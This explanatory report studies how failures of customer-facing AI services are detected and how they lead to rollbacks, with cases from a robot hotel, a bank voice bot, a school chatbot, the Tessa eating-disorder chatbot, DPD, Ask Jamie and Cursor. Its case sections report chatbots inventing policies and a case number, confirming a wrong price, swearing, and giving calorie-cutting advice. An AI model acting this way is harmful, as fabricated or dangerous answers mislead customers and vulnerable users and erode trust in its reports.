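# Who Detects Failures in AI Services That Are Later Withdrawn

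## What counts as a rollback, and how detection is traced

Since the 2010s, hotels, restaurants, airlines, charities and government offices have used robots, chatbots and voice systems for work that receptionists, order-takers and call-centre staff previously did. Some later switched the system off, cut back what it could do, or gave the work back to people. Many of these reversals stemmed from a failure, such as a chatbot misstating a rule or a robot making more work than it saved. The person who found the failure might be an employee working alongside the system, a customer, a reporter or an auditor, and often had no power to stop the service. Finding a failure, making it public and acting on it are therefore separate events, sometimes months apart.

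From here on, an AI service is a robot, chatbot or voice system that deals directly with customers or the public in place of staff. A benefits agency's fraud-scoring program is not one, because no claimant deals with it directly. The operator is the organisation that offers the service to the public, and the supplier is the company that builds the system or the model behind it, though one organisation can be both.

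The EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses "deployer" for what this report calls the operator and "provider" for the supplier. The Act's "operator" covers the whole supply chain, including importers and distributors. In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system off the market, and "recall" includes taking a running system out of service. This report uses "withdrawal" and "recall" in their everyday sense.

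### Four outcomes

A rollback is a decision to withdraw an AI service, narrow what it may do, or return its work to people. It can take four forms, and one case may combine several.

In a full withdrawal, the operator takes the whole service out of use. In a narrowing, the service keeps running but stops answering questions on some subject or runs in fewer places. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, similarly distinguishes disabling a system or one of its features from limiting the regions, sectors or situations in which an organisation uses it. In a return of work to staff, people take the task back, sometimes with the AI still assisting them. The fourth form is a trial that ends without renewal.

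That last outcome need not be a failure. The AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing to gather data. A trial that ends on schedule after showing that a system is not worth its price has served its purpose. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) argue more broadly that abandoning an AI system is "not inherently negative or positive", because it can spare the public a useless product or deprive them of a good one that ran into practical trouble. Of the 91 publicly documented abandonments they examined, 85% came after deployment and 5% at the pilot stage.

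A change counts as a rollback only if the service does less afterwards, which excludes repairs. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) also separates repair, which keeps a system running and tries to improve it, from abandonment, which it defines as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. "Rollback" is wider than abandonment because it includes narrowing a service, as well as decisions that operators made over cost or poor service. For example, correcting a document that a chatbot relies on is a repair if the chatbot goes on answering the same questions, but blocking all questions on the subject is a narrowing and therefore a rollback.

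Few of these decisions are final. Popchanovska and colleagues label temporary shutdowns and later restorations separately, and this report also counts a pause as a rollback, with an end date. Chappidi and Singh had to drop many candidate cases because the system had returned or had never been fully withdrawn. Uber, for instance, suspended its vehicles in Tempe and then continued operations in Pittsburgh, and the recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept the rest.

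### How a wrong answer comes about

Many customer-service chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages in the operator's documents that seem relevant to the customer's question, and a language model uses them to write a reply. This reduces the rate of invented content but doesn't eliminate it, as *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) explains. The reply can still include a date or figure that none of the passages contain, and "nothing in the writing marks it out". A typical error occurs when the documents don't contain the answer. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asks how much a company raised in large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but doesn't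 mention fundraising, and the system replies that the company raised nothing, when it should have said that it could not tell.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead of declining to answer because training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank scores no better than a wrong answer. Commercial products differ considerably in how well they limit this. For *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Do Rosario, Younes and Pires loaded the same thousand documents into three products and included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, asking each three times. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 times, OpenAI's 12 times, and the system of CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' own employer, 9 times, though the instructions given to the three were not identical. Over the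 full set of questions, all three were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered, so a customer who has had good answers before has little reason to doubt a bad one.

An error can enter a voice-ordering system at any of several stages. In *Transforming NLU with Babylon*, Varzaneh, Voladoddi and colleagues (2024) describe the drive-thru system they worked on at IBM. Speech recognition turns the sound into phonemes, the small units of speech. A second model translates the phonemes into codes for what the customer wants, such as adding a coffee and leaving out the sugar. A third component updates the order, and synthetic speech reads out a reply. The system has to cope with background noise, accents and customers who change their minds while ordering. On 5,587 orders from real drive-thrus, the best model's codes matched the correct ones exactly about 90% of the time.

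*Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) separates detectable errors, where the output is malformed or the system refuses the order and can ask again, from silent ones, where a well-formed ticket prints for an order nobody placed. The paper's small model got 1,197 of 1,357 pizza orders right and made 111 detectable errors and 49 silent ones, so about three in ten mistakes would have passed a format check. These were typed orders, and the proportion at a noisy drive-thru could be quite different. In any setting, though, a format check can confirm that a ticket is well formed but not that it matches what the customer meant.

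Wrong answers read as well as right ones because the same process writes both. Fluency comes from training on language and doesn't show that anything has checked the content. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Labels are of limited help. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 5,151 people that confidence ratings and source references had a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct. Customers usually discover an error through its consequences, such as a refund that doesn't arrive or a bag that contains the wrong food.

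### Four questions for every case

Internal monitoring means the operator's own checks on the running service, such as transcript review, accuracy figures and user ratings. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by how they are discovered. Detection is immediate when an alert fires within minutes and delayed when discovery takes hours or days. A silent failure surfaces only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. According to Bajaj, the expected time to detect a silent failure is infinite if the set of monitors never changes. The failure goes undetected until somebody adds a monitor, harm becomes visible elsewhere, or a person reads the output.

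A failure's detection channel is the route by which it became known. The channel can be staff, customers, the press, courts, auditors or internal monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that regulations and standards typically place the main duty to monitor a system on the organisations that develop or deploy it, but that effective monitoring also needs users, outside auditors, researchers and incident databases. These databases are public collections of reported AI failures, compiled mostly from news coverage.

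To keep the channels apart, every case faces the same four questions:

- Who first noticed the error?
- Who made it public?
- Who decided on the rollback?
- What reason did the decision-maker give?

A failure is often discovered, publicized and acted on by different people. Johnson and colleagues reconstructed 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and divided the path to abandonment into six phases that may repeat or overlap: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", the period after the decision. A customer may discover a failure, a newspaper may publicize it and a board may decide to withdraw the service. Anyone who looked only at the newspaper report would credit journalists with the customer's discovery.

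The stated reason for a rollback needs separate treatment because it may not be the real one. Relatively few owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues publicly explained their decisions, and the researchers suspect that shareholders or financial projections played a part that public sources do not show. Chappidi and Singh describe the case of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University. Critics had objected to its misinformation, but the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintenance as a factor. So a rollback that follows the exposure of a failure did not necessarily happen because of it. Showing that it did takes further evidence, such as an internal document or a decision within days of the exposure.

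### Five dates and two delays

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Error begins | The service first gives the wrong answer or first does the job badly |
| Someone notices | A person or an automatic check, inside or outside the operator, identifies the error |
| Operator knows | Word reaches somebody at the operator with authority to change or stop the service |
| Public knows | A post, article, ruling or report puts the error where anyone can read it |
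| Service withdrawn | The rollback takes effect, whichever form it takes |

Two delays follow from these dates:

Detection delay = operator knows − error begins

Withdrawal delay = service withdrawn − operator knows

The distinction between noticing and knowing matters most for staff. A receptionist who sees a robot fail every night has noticed the failure, but under this definition the operator does not know about it until a manager with the power to act hears of it. The dates also may not follow the order of the table. An operator may first learn of an error from a newspaper, and a service may be withdrawn long before the public hears why. If a trial ended on schedule, the withdrawal delay depends on the planned end date and is little evidence of how the operator responded.

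Exact dates are rare. Johnson and colleagues recorded events only by month and year, and many public accounts are no more precise. An analyst can still calculate a range for the detection delay by giving each uncertain date an earliest and a latest value. The shortest possible delay runs from the latest start to the earliest end, or is zero if the two date ranges overlap. The longest runs from the earliest start to the latest end. For example, an error that began "in March" and reached the operator "in May" took between 31 and 91 days to detect. If no evidence dates the start, the earliest possible date is the launch of the service and the latest is the first time anyone noticed the error. An operator's first public response gives the latest date by which it knew of the error, since it may have known for longer than it admits.

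In an invented example, a furniture shop's chatbot answers questions about returns. On 10 April the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, but the old policy stays in the chatbot's documents, so it keeps quoting 60. On 2 May a branch refuses a customer's return, and she notices that the branch's policy contradicts the chatbot's answer. Her complaint reaches the head of customer service on 16 May. A local newspaper prints her story on 30 May, and on 13 June the shop removes the chatbot, citing a website redesign.

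The detection delay is 36 days. Nobody noticed the failure for the first 22 days, and for the next 14 a customer knew about it but the shop's management did not. The withdrawal delay is 28 days. The customer noticed the failure, a newspaper reported it, and management decided to withdraw the chatbot, with a redesign given as the reason. The newspaper report may well have hastened the withdrawal, since the chatbot stayed up for two weeks while the failure was known privately and only two more after it became public, but the dates alone cannot show whether it did.

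Suppose that the shop never disclosed when the complaint reached its management, and that the newspaper quoted the head of customer service. Management then learned of the error sometime from 2 May to 30 May. The detection delay becomes 22 to 50 days and the withdrawal delay 14 to 42. Their sum is still 64 days, because each day added to the detection delay is taken from the withdrawal delay. When an operator doesn't disclose when it learned of an error, it is often possible to tell how long the public was exposed to the error, but much harder to tell how much of that time passed before the operator knew.

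### Which cases qualify

Earlier collections are broader. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) summarises a study of 61 cancelled government projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, including systems to detect crime or spot fraud. The sections that follow cover fewer cases, all involving services that dealt with people directly. Each case had to have a public record, such as a news report, ruling, audit, company statement or research paper, and the record had to identify a detection channel. Both requirements favour failures that outsiders saw. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) makes a similar point about incident data, in which failures that an organisation finds and fixes internally are probably under-represented.

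## Staff who worked beside the system: hotel robots and other cases

Employees who work next to an AI service are often the first to encounter its failures, because when it fails at a task, such as checking in a guest, they do it by hand. The extra work leads to overtime, queues or complaints to a manager. The manager may attribute these to the system or to something else, such as a busy season or a staff shortage.

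When staff make up for a system's failure, the operator tends not to see it. A hotel guest has less reason to complain if a receptionist steps in to help, and payroll records show how many hours people worked but not which machine made those hours necessary. An operator can therefore pay staff to cover for a failure every week without knowing about it. Drive-thru crews do the same kind of repair when they take over an order from a voice system.

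### The Henn na Hotel

The Henn na ("strange") Hotel opened in July 2015 at a theme park in Sasebo, in western Japan. *Smart, Weird and Wonderful* (2016), in the government magazine Highlighting Japan, described a management concept meant to reduce labour costs. Hideo Sawada, president of HIS, the travel company that owns the hotel, wanted robots to make up 90% of the staff, according to Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel*. The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on guests, an employee, the general manager and Sawada.

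The hotel started with around 80 robots. The first reactions were good, so it added more, largely to entertain guests, and eventually had 243. Takeyoshi Oe, the general manager, said problems started to pile up then. By mid-January 2019 the hotel had removed more than half of the robots, many of them because they made more work than they saved. A 2019 note on a blog post, *Staying in a Robot Hotel (Henn na Hotel, Nagasaki)* (2017), gives the number left as 85, which would mean that 158 robots, or about 65%, had been removed.

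The best-known failure was Churi, a doll-like assistant in each room that made small talk and adjusted the heating and lights. Yoshihisa Ishikawa, a guest, woke every few hours because Churi kept asking him to repeat his request. At six in the morning he realised that his snoring was setting it off. Other guests asked Churi when the theme park opened and got no useful answer, and the South China Morning Post's *AI fail* added that it had trouble understanding accents.

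Another guest, Atsushi Nishiguchi, lost patience with Churi in 2017 and wanted to call reception, but his room had no telephone because Churi was supposed to handle requests. He called the hotel's main number from his mobile instead. By replacing the telephone, the hotel had also removed the easiest way for guests to tell a person that the robot didn't work.

Two robot velociraptors and a humanoid robot greeted arriving guests at the front desk. *Service robots in the hospitality industry* (Reis, Melão and colleagues, 2020) explains that these robots reacted when a guest pressed a button and used no speech recognition, so they couldn't answer spoken questions. Employees had to photocopy foreign guests' passports. A separate concierge robot couldn't answer questions about flight times and sights in nearby cities. The hotel removed it, and an employee now usually stands in the lobby to take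 such questions.

Reports differ on what became of the dinosaurs. The South China Morning Post reported that the chain had withdrawn them from its front desks, while The Wall Street Journal described them as still checking guests in with human help. *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?*, a WIRED article from August 2025, described dinosaurs greeting guests at the chain's hotels in Kyoto and Osaka.

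Two luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms. They needed flat ground and could malfunction if they got wet on the way to the annexes. Taishi Mito, who stayed in 2017, found them slow and noisy and said they got stuck trying to pass each other. Much of this hardly needed detecting, since the floor plan was enough to work out which rooms the carriers couldn't reach. *Interim Research Report of the SIP Project* (Kamiyama and Matsuoka, 2025) found similar trouble at Japanese resort hotels, where reception, cleaning and serving robots lightened the work but still had problems with steps, noise and safety.

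The lobby dancers, a troupe of human- and dog-shaped robots, needed charging and upkeep. When Toshifumi Nakamura visited in mid-2016, about half of them seemed to be broken or out of charge. Oe said that the hotel increased overtime for its human staff to handle the extra work. This is about as clear as the evidence of staff repair gets in public accounts of AI services, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Japan's Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019), in the trade outlet Hotel Management, reported that employees worked overtime to repair robots. Oe had mentioned only extra work, which could equally have meant answering calls and copying passports.

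One robot, a large mechanical arm that moved luggage in and out of storage boxes, did not cause these problems, and the hotel kept it. The arm did a single fixed task and had no conversations.

### Who found the hotel's failures

Guests and employees both noticed the hotel robots' failures, and it is hard to say who noticed first. Guests were alone with Churi in their rooms at night, so employees learned of its failures when guests called them. At the check-in desk, employees could see failures themselves. An employee who had worked there for three years told The Wall Street Journal, "It's easier now that we're not being frequently called by guests". The remark shows that the same failures led guests to complain and made work for staff. It also shows that the decision to withdraw robots came before the interview, because the calls had already dropped off by then.

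The newspaper publicised the failure but neither discovered it nor caused the rollback. The AI Incident Database lists the case as "Robots in Japanese Hotel Annoyed Guests and Failed to Handle Simple Tasks", which doesn't mention the employees who had been doing the robots' work.

Guests also left far more evidence than staff. *What causes the adoption failure of service robots?* (Bhimasta and Kuo, 2019) collected 250 negative reviews of the hotel from four booking sites and sorted the complaints into six themes, including the robots' usefulness and the need for human intervention. Because it used only negative reviews, the study can't show how common bad stays were. Some stays went well. *Staying in a Robot Hotel (Henn na Hotel, Nagasaki)* describes a voice check-in in Japanese in which the terminal got the guest's name right the first time. A manager who tried the equipment in Japanese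 might also have thought it worked well.

There is much less research on employees, and Reis and colleagues note that studies of how people react to service robots have mostly taken the customer's perspective. The AIR Special Interest Group's *Changing Workplace* (October 2016) is an early exception, based on a visit to the hotel and interviews by a group of Japanese researchers. It describes the ingenuity that running the hotel required, and cases where employees and guests had or hadn't adapted to the robots. Some of the friction was therefore on record more than two years before the newspaper story.

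The company gave several reasons for the rollback. Oe cited the cost of frequent replacements and the age of Churi, which he compared to a four-year-old phone. Tatsuya Fukuda, who oversaw the chain's development, told the South China Morning Post that the hotel was bringing people back to maintain its standard of service. Sawada said that using robots teaches you where "they aren't needed—or just annoy people". Given the overtime, extra work for employees was probably part of the decision, but nobody at the company called it the deciding factor.

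Nobody reported when Oe first connected the overtime to the robots. A guest saw broken dancing robots in mid-2016 and the removals were public by January 2019, so some of the trouble lasted up to two and a half years. It is impossible to tell how much of that was detection delay, but the overtime suggests that managers knew about the workload well before they removed the robots.

The rollback was also partial. *Potentials and Issues of An Robot Hotel* (Kodama, 2020) reports that RoBoHoN, a newer communication robot, replaced every Churi and that 16 kinds of robot went out of use. By 2025 the chain had about 150 robots at 14 hotels and described its staffing as a mix of humans and humanoids. Guests at its Hamamatsucho branch in Tokyo now have a telephone to call the manager.

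### A shop robot whose managers were on the spot

A robot called Fabio worked in an Edinburgh grocery shop as part of a one-week trial for the BBC series *Six Robots & Us*. Oliver Lemon, the Heriot-Watt University professor whose group supplied the robot, had agreed to the trial. In January 2018 news outlets reported that the shop had fired Fabio after a week, and NDTV's *Robotic Assistant At UK Store Fired For Putting Off Customers* (2018) reported that it had started work "last week". "'Fired' is not what happened", Lemon told Axios for *What really happened to Fabio the robot* (2018). The trial was probably over well before these reports, because the University of Plymouth, which programmed a different robot for the series, had announced the broadcast for 27 and 28 December.

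Fabio therefore belongs with trials that ended without renewal, though it did fail at its main job. According to a Daily Telegraph story reprinted in the NZ Herald, it had directions to hundreds of items but had difficulty with some accents. In Business Standard's *Robot fired after putting off customers at UK store*, Luisa Margiotta, who managed the family-owned chain, gave a more basic reason, that the robot couldn't move around the shop to lead customers to what they wanted. The family moved it to menial tasks within the week.

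The managers ran the shop themselves, so nobody had to report the failure to them. It can't have gone unnoticed for longer than the trial lasted. Employees' feelings about the robot would have been a poor guide to whether it was failing, since NDTV reported that they had become quite attached to it. At a large company, the person who sees a failure seldom works in the same place as the person who can end the service.

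### Rising calls at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank justified the cuts by saying that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reported.

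Employees told their union that calls were going up. Managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. This is a nearly pure case of detection by staff. Nobody needed to inspect the voice bot, because the amount of work still reaching people showed that it was failing.

Both sides' figures could have been right. Suppose the bot handled 2,000 calls a week, as the bank claimed, but customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before. Employees would then have answered 1,000 more calls a week. Overtime shows that an employer still needs the people it is about to dismiss, which was the question in dispute, but it doesn't by itself show that a bot works badly.

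The bank had the call figures and refused to share them, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had increased and that the jobs weren't redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of reporting by the Australian Financial Review. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them stay, move to other roles or leave, as Chalmers (2025) reported in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'*. It also confirmed to Information Age that its decision about the jobs had been wrong.

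According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue over several months. So managers saw the extra work, and were arranging the overtime themselves, but wrongly treated it as temporary.

News of the reversal broke on 21 August, between 21 and 51 days after the July announcement, depending on its exact date. The bank gave way while the case was still open, with another hearing due on 25 August. The tribunal seems to have added pressure, since the bank had resisted its employees' account for weeks and conceded after the union took it there. The bank reversed the job cuts, but its reported statements didn't announce an end to the voice bot. The case counts as a rollback only in that people kept work the bank had meant to give to the bot.

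### The warning about the Los Angeles chatbot

Someone inside the company that supplied "Ed", a chatbot for pupils and parents in Los Angeles, gave a warning, but the service ended for another reason. The Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed on 20 March 2024. AllHere Education, a Boston company, built it under a $6 million project, as Chapman (2024) reported in *Future of LAUSD's AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch*. Ed used large amounts of pupil data, including academic performance and special education arrangements, to answer questions such as a parent's about a child's mathematics grade.

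Chris Whiteley was a senior director of software engineering at AllHere until the company laid him off that April. He told district officials, the district's independent inspector general and state education officials that the chatbot probably broke the district's privacy rules and exposed sensitive information to hackers, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*. The problem lay in the prompts that the chatbot sent to its underlying language model. Whiteley said that every prompt included pupils' personal details, even when they were irrelevant to the question, according to Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*.

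A teacher or parent who got a correct answer from Ed would have had no sign of this. Only people who could see the prompts, mostly the supplier's engineers, would have noticed it. The district defended its privacy practices and said it had closely reviewed the platform throughout development, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

By 26 June the supplier, AllHere, had lost most of its employees, and its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had left her job. Its chief technology officer told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that he was staying on with "a very small team" to keep Ed running and help with an orderly transition. In mid-July Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the company's collapse had forced the district to shut Ed down. By then the inspector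 general's office had opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley about his claims.

Ed lasted less than four months, and the reported cause of its withdrawal was the supplier's collapse. There is no sign that the district withdrew the chatbot because of the whistleblower's privacy warning, though the dates alone could suggest it. Without the collapse, Ed might well have kept running while investigators worked.

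AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with fraud two months later. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in connection with the AllHere contract. Carvalho denied wrongdoing and had not been charged when Education Week (2026) reviewed the case in June. He resigned on 21 June, according to *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI* (Butcher and Smith, 2026).

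### Who is left to notice

An employer that automates a service often removes the people best placed to see it fail. The Henn na Hotel cut its human staff to seven when things went well at first, according to Raconteur. Reis and colleagues give the same number for a 98-room hotel, compared with at least 30 employees at a conventional hotel of similar size. The Independent saw no humans working there when it visited in 2017, as it recalled in *Japan robot hotel fires most of its 'annoying' robotic staff*. Kodama doubted that around ten employees per hotel could cope when robots broke down, especially as charging and maintenance also took up their time.

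When there are fewer employees, the signs of failure appear elsewhere. If Commonwealth Bank had already dismissed the 45 employees when calls rose, customers would probably have waited longer, and fewer people at the bank could have explained why.

Employees' positions could also make it harder for them to speak openly or be believed. The hotel employee spoke to a newspaper anonymously, after the robots had gone. The bank's employees had an obvious interest in showing that the bank still needed them, which gave managers a reason to discount what they said, even though it turned out to be right. Whiteley had already lost his job, which may have made it easier to speak, but an employer can dismiss a former employee's warning as a grudge. The bank's employees had a union that could gather their accounts and take them to a tribunal, and theirs is the only one of these cases in which employees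 visibly forced a decision.

Fear of losing their jobs may well keep other employees quiet. These cases can't show how often this happens, because a worker who fixes a failure and tells nobody leaves no public record. Habit or kindness to the customer might also lead employees to fix failures without reporting them, which would leave no public record either.

An operator could avoid some of this by recording each time an employee has to step in, so that detection doesn't depend on complaints. But the total can rise simply because there are more robots. The Henn na Hotel went from about 80 robots to 243, and if each had needed as much help as before, the work would have roughly tripled without any robot getting worse. Tracking interventions per robot, or per guest served, would account for this growth. The record would still miss failures that no employee hears about, and would have included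 Ishikawa's interrupted night only if he had told someone at the desk.

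## Customers who published what the chatbot said

Several operators have withdrawn a chatbot soon after customers posted its answers online. When a customer uses a company's chatbot from home, there is usually no employee present to notice a bad answer. The operator may keep a transcript, but until somebody reads it, only the customer has seen the failure.

### From a wrong answer to a public post

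A screenshot works as detection only if the customer recognises that something is wrong, keeps a copy of the conversation, publishes it, and gets the attention of somebody who can act. Callers to a voice assistant have no text to copy, so they can usually only describe what they heard.

Customers don't need an audience to complain privately, and a private complaint lets the operator correct an answer without embarrassment. But the operator alone decides how serious the problem is, and other customers never learn that they should check what the chatbot told them.

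A customer's complaint may not reach a person. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a case at Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription. The company emailed a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, but the 24 was a typo for 48. The customer wrote back to check. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, an AI agent confirmed the wrong figure, saying the subscription "will indeed be changing", and apologised for "unclear messaging". The company shut the agent down and then explained itself to SmartCompany, the news outlet that first reported the story.

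Mitchell also reports that Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator, spent days in 2026 asking Facebook's AI support agent to pass his request to a person. The agent gave him a case number, then agreed that it had made the number up when he accused it of doing so. Its agreement is weak evidence because his accusation prompted it, but dozens of messages had brought Bennett no help. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). More complaints should then reach an employee, who would still have to pass them on to whoever runs the chatbot.

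### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website from February 2022. People complained about it both privately and publicly, so this case allows a comparison of the two.

University researchers had built Tessa as a rule-based chatbot, which picks from answers people wrote in advance. During development, they read its transcripts every month, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). When one user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The researchers rewrote replies like this one, and they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. The reading took at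 most 60 hours over six months.

A randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or to a waiting list. After six months, the Tessa group's concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more than the waiting-list group's (effect size 0.19), and their odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it contained an AI algorithm. But according to Chan and colleagues, the algorithm classified comments as positive or negative to help Tessa choose among prepared replies, so it could lead to the wrong reply but couldn't write a new one.

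That changed later in 2022, when Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a feature that generated answers. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said the contract allowed this, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had consulted the charity. She told TheWrap, for *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the arrangement had "zero opportunity for generative programming". Either way, the trial had tested a different system from the one visitors were now using.

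Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes two earlier problems that stayed private and didn't lead to Tessa being taken offline. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with foods like fruit. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws attributed it to a prepared script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research team, denied that her team had written it. In early 2023, Rauws said, NEDA told Cass that an answer from the generative feature had broken the charity's guidelines, and Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

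On 24 May 2023 NPR reported that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently unionised, while promoting Tessa. The news drew people to the website, and many tested the chatbot. On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply included tips on healthy eating. When she asked for details, Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day.

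Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram. The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that Sarah Chase, a NEDA vice president, commented that "this is a flat out lie" and, by Maxwell's account, deleted her comments after asking for screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then got much the same advice and posted her own screenshots, as Fortune (2023) reported. A result that a second person has reproduced is much harder to dismiss as fake than one person's screenshot. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had sent her screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

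The withdrawal delay therefore looks like a day at most. But if Rauws was right about early 2023, NEDA already knew that the generative feature could break its guidelines, and the delay could be as long as 149 days. Counting from Ostroff's complaint would make it 211 to 241 days, but that is hard to justify if her answer came from a script that was then removed. As for detection, if the fault began with the generative feature, it existed for 5 to 15 months before Maxwell's post.

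The private complaints led to repairs, while the public one led to Tessa's withdrawal. Publicity probably explains much of this, but the cases also differed in other ways. The public complaint was about calorie targets, which are more alarming than the advice about snacks reported privately. NEDA also said it had believed until then that Tessa was still running on the original closed system.

### DPD, Ask Jamie and Cursor

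In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, used the delivery company DPD's chatbot to try to find a missing parcel. It couldn't give him any information, transfer him to a person or supply a call-centre number, he said in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. So he asked it for a joke. As he experimented further, the chatbot swore and wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, and he posted the results on X on 18 January. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post got 800,000 views in 24 hours.

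DPD blamed a system update made the day before its statement and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. The part of the statement that Fortune (2024) quoted doesn't mention Beauchamp's original problem, that the chatbot was no help in finding a parcel. That problem may have existed long before the update. A post about it alone would have been duller and probably wouldn't have drawn 800,000 people.

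A similar failure had amused people in Singapore in 2021. A visitor to the health ministry's website wrote that their daughter had tested positive for Covid-19 and asked what to do. "Ask Jamie", a virtual assistant used across government websites, advised safe sex "for at least the whole duration of your female partner's pregnancy", as Malay Mail (2021) reported. The chatbot also responded to a question about rapid tests with an answer about polio vaccines, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MOH suspends 'Ask Jamie' chatbot for misaligned responses to COVID-19 queries*.

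The Ministry of Health's chatbot, Ask Jamie, answered questions about Covid-19 with advice on safe sex. It had probably matched them to the wrong stored answer, since the advice would suit an infection that endangers a pregnancy, such as Zika. GovTech's *'Ask Jamie' Virtual Assistant* explains that the assistant can also fetch answers from other agencies, which gives it more wrong answers to pick from. People could see the mistake without medical training. *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* (How, 2021) reports about 3,200 upvotes for a Reddit post about it, and similar screenshots circulated on WhatsApp. The ministry disabled the assistant on 4 October.

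Customers of Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, spread a chatbot's wrong answer because they believed it. In April 2025 a user found that logging in on one computer ended the session on another. The user emailed support, and a bot named Sam replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". The user didn't suspect that Sam was a bot and posted about the exchange on Reddit, where others took it as confirmation of a new policy, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). Moderators deleted the post after the story had spread.

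No such policy existed. Fortune reported that Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, corrected the claim on Reddit. eWeek described threats to cancel, while CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* described a wave of cancellations. The customers had noticed the logouts and disliked the rule, but they couldn't tell that it was invented. Only the company knew that, and it probably learned of the error by reading their complaints.

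| Case | Error began | Operator knew | Service withdrawn | Detection delay | Withdrawal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | 2022, after February | 29 May 2023, possibly months earlier | 30 May 2023 | Up to 15 months | 1 day, possibly up to 149 |
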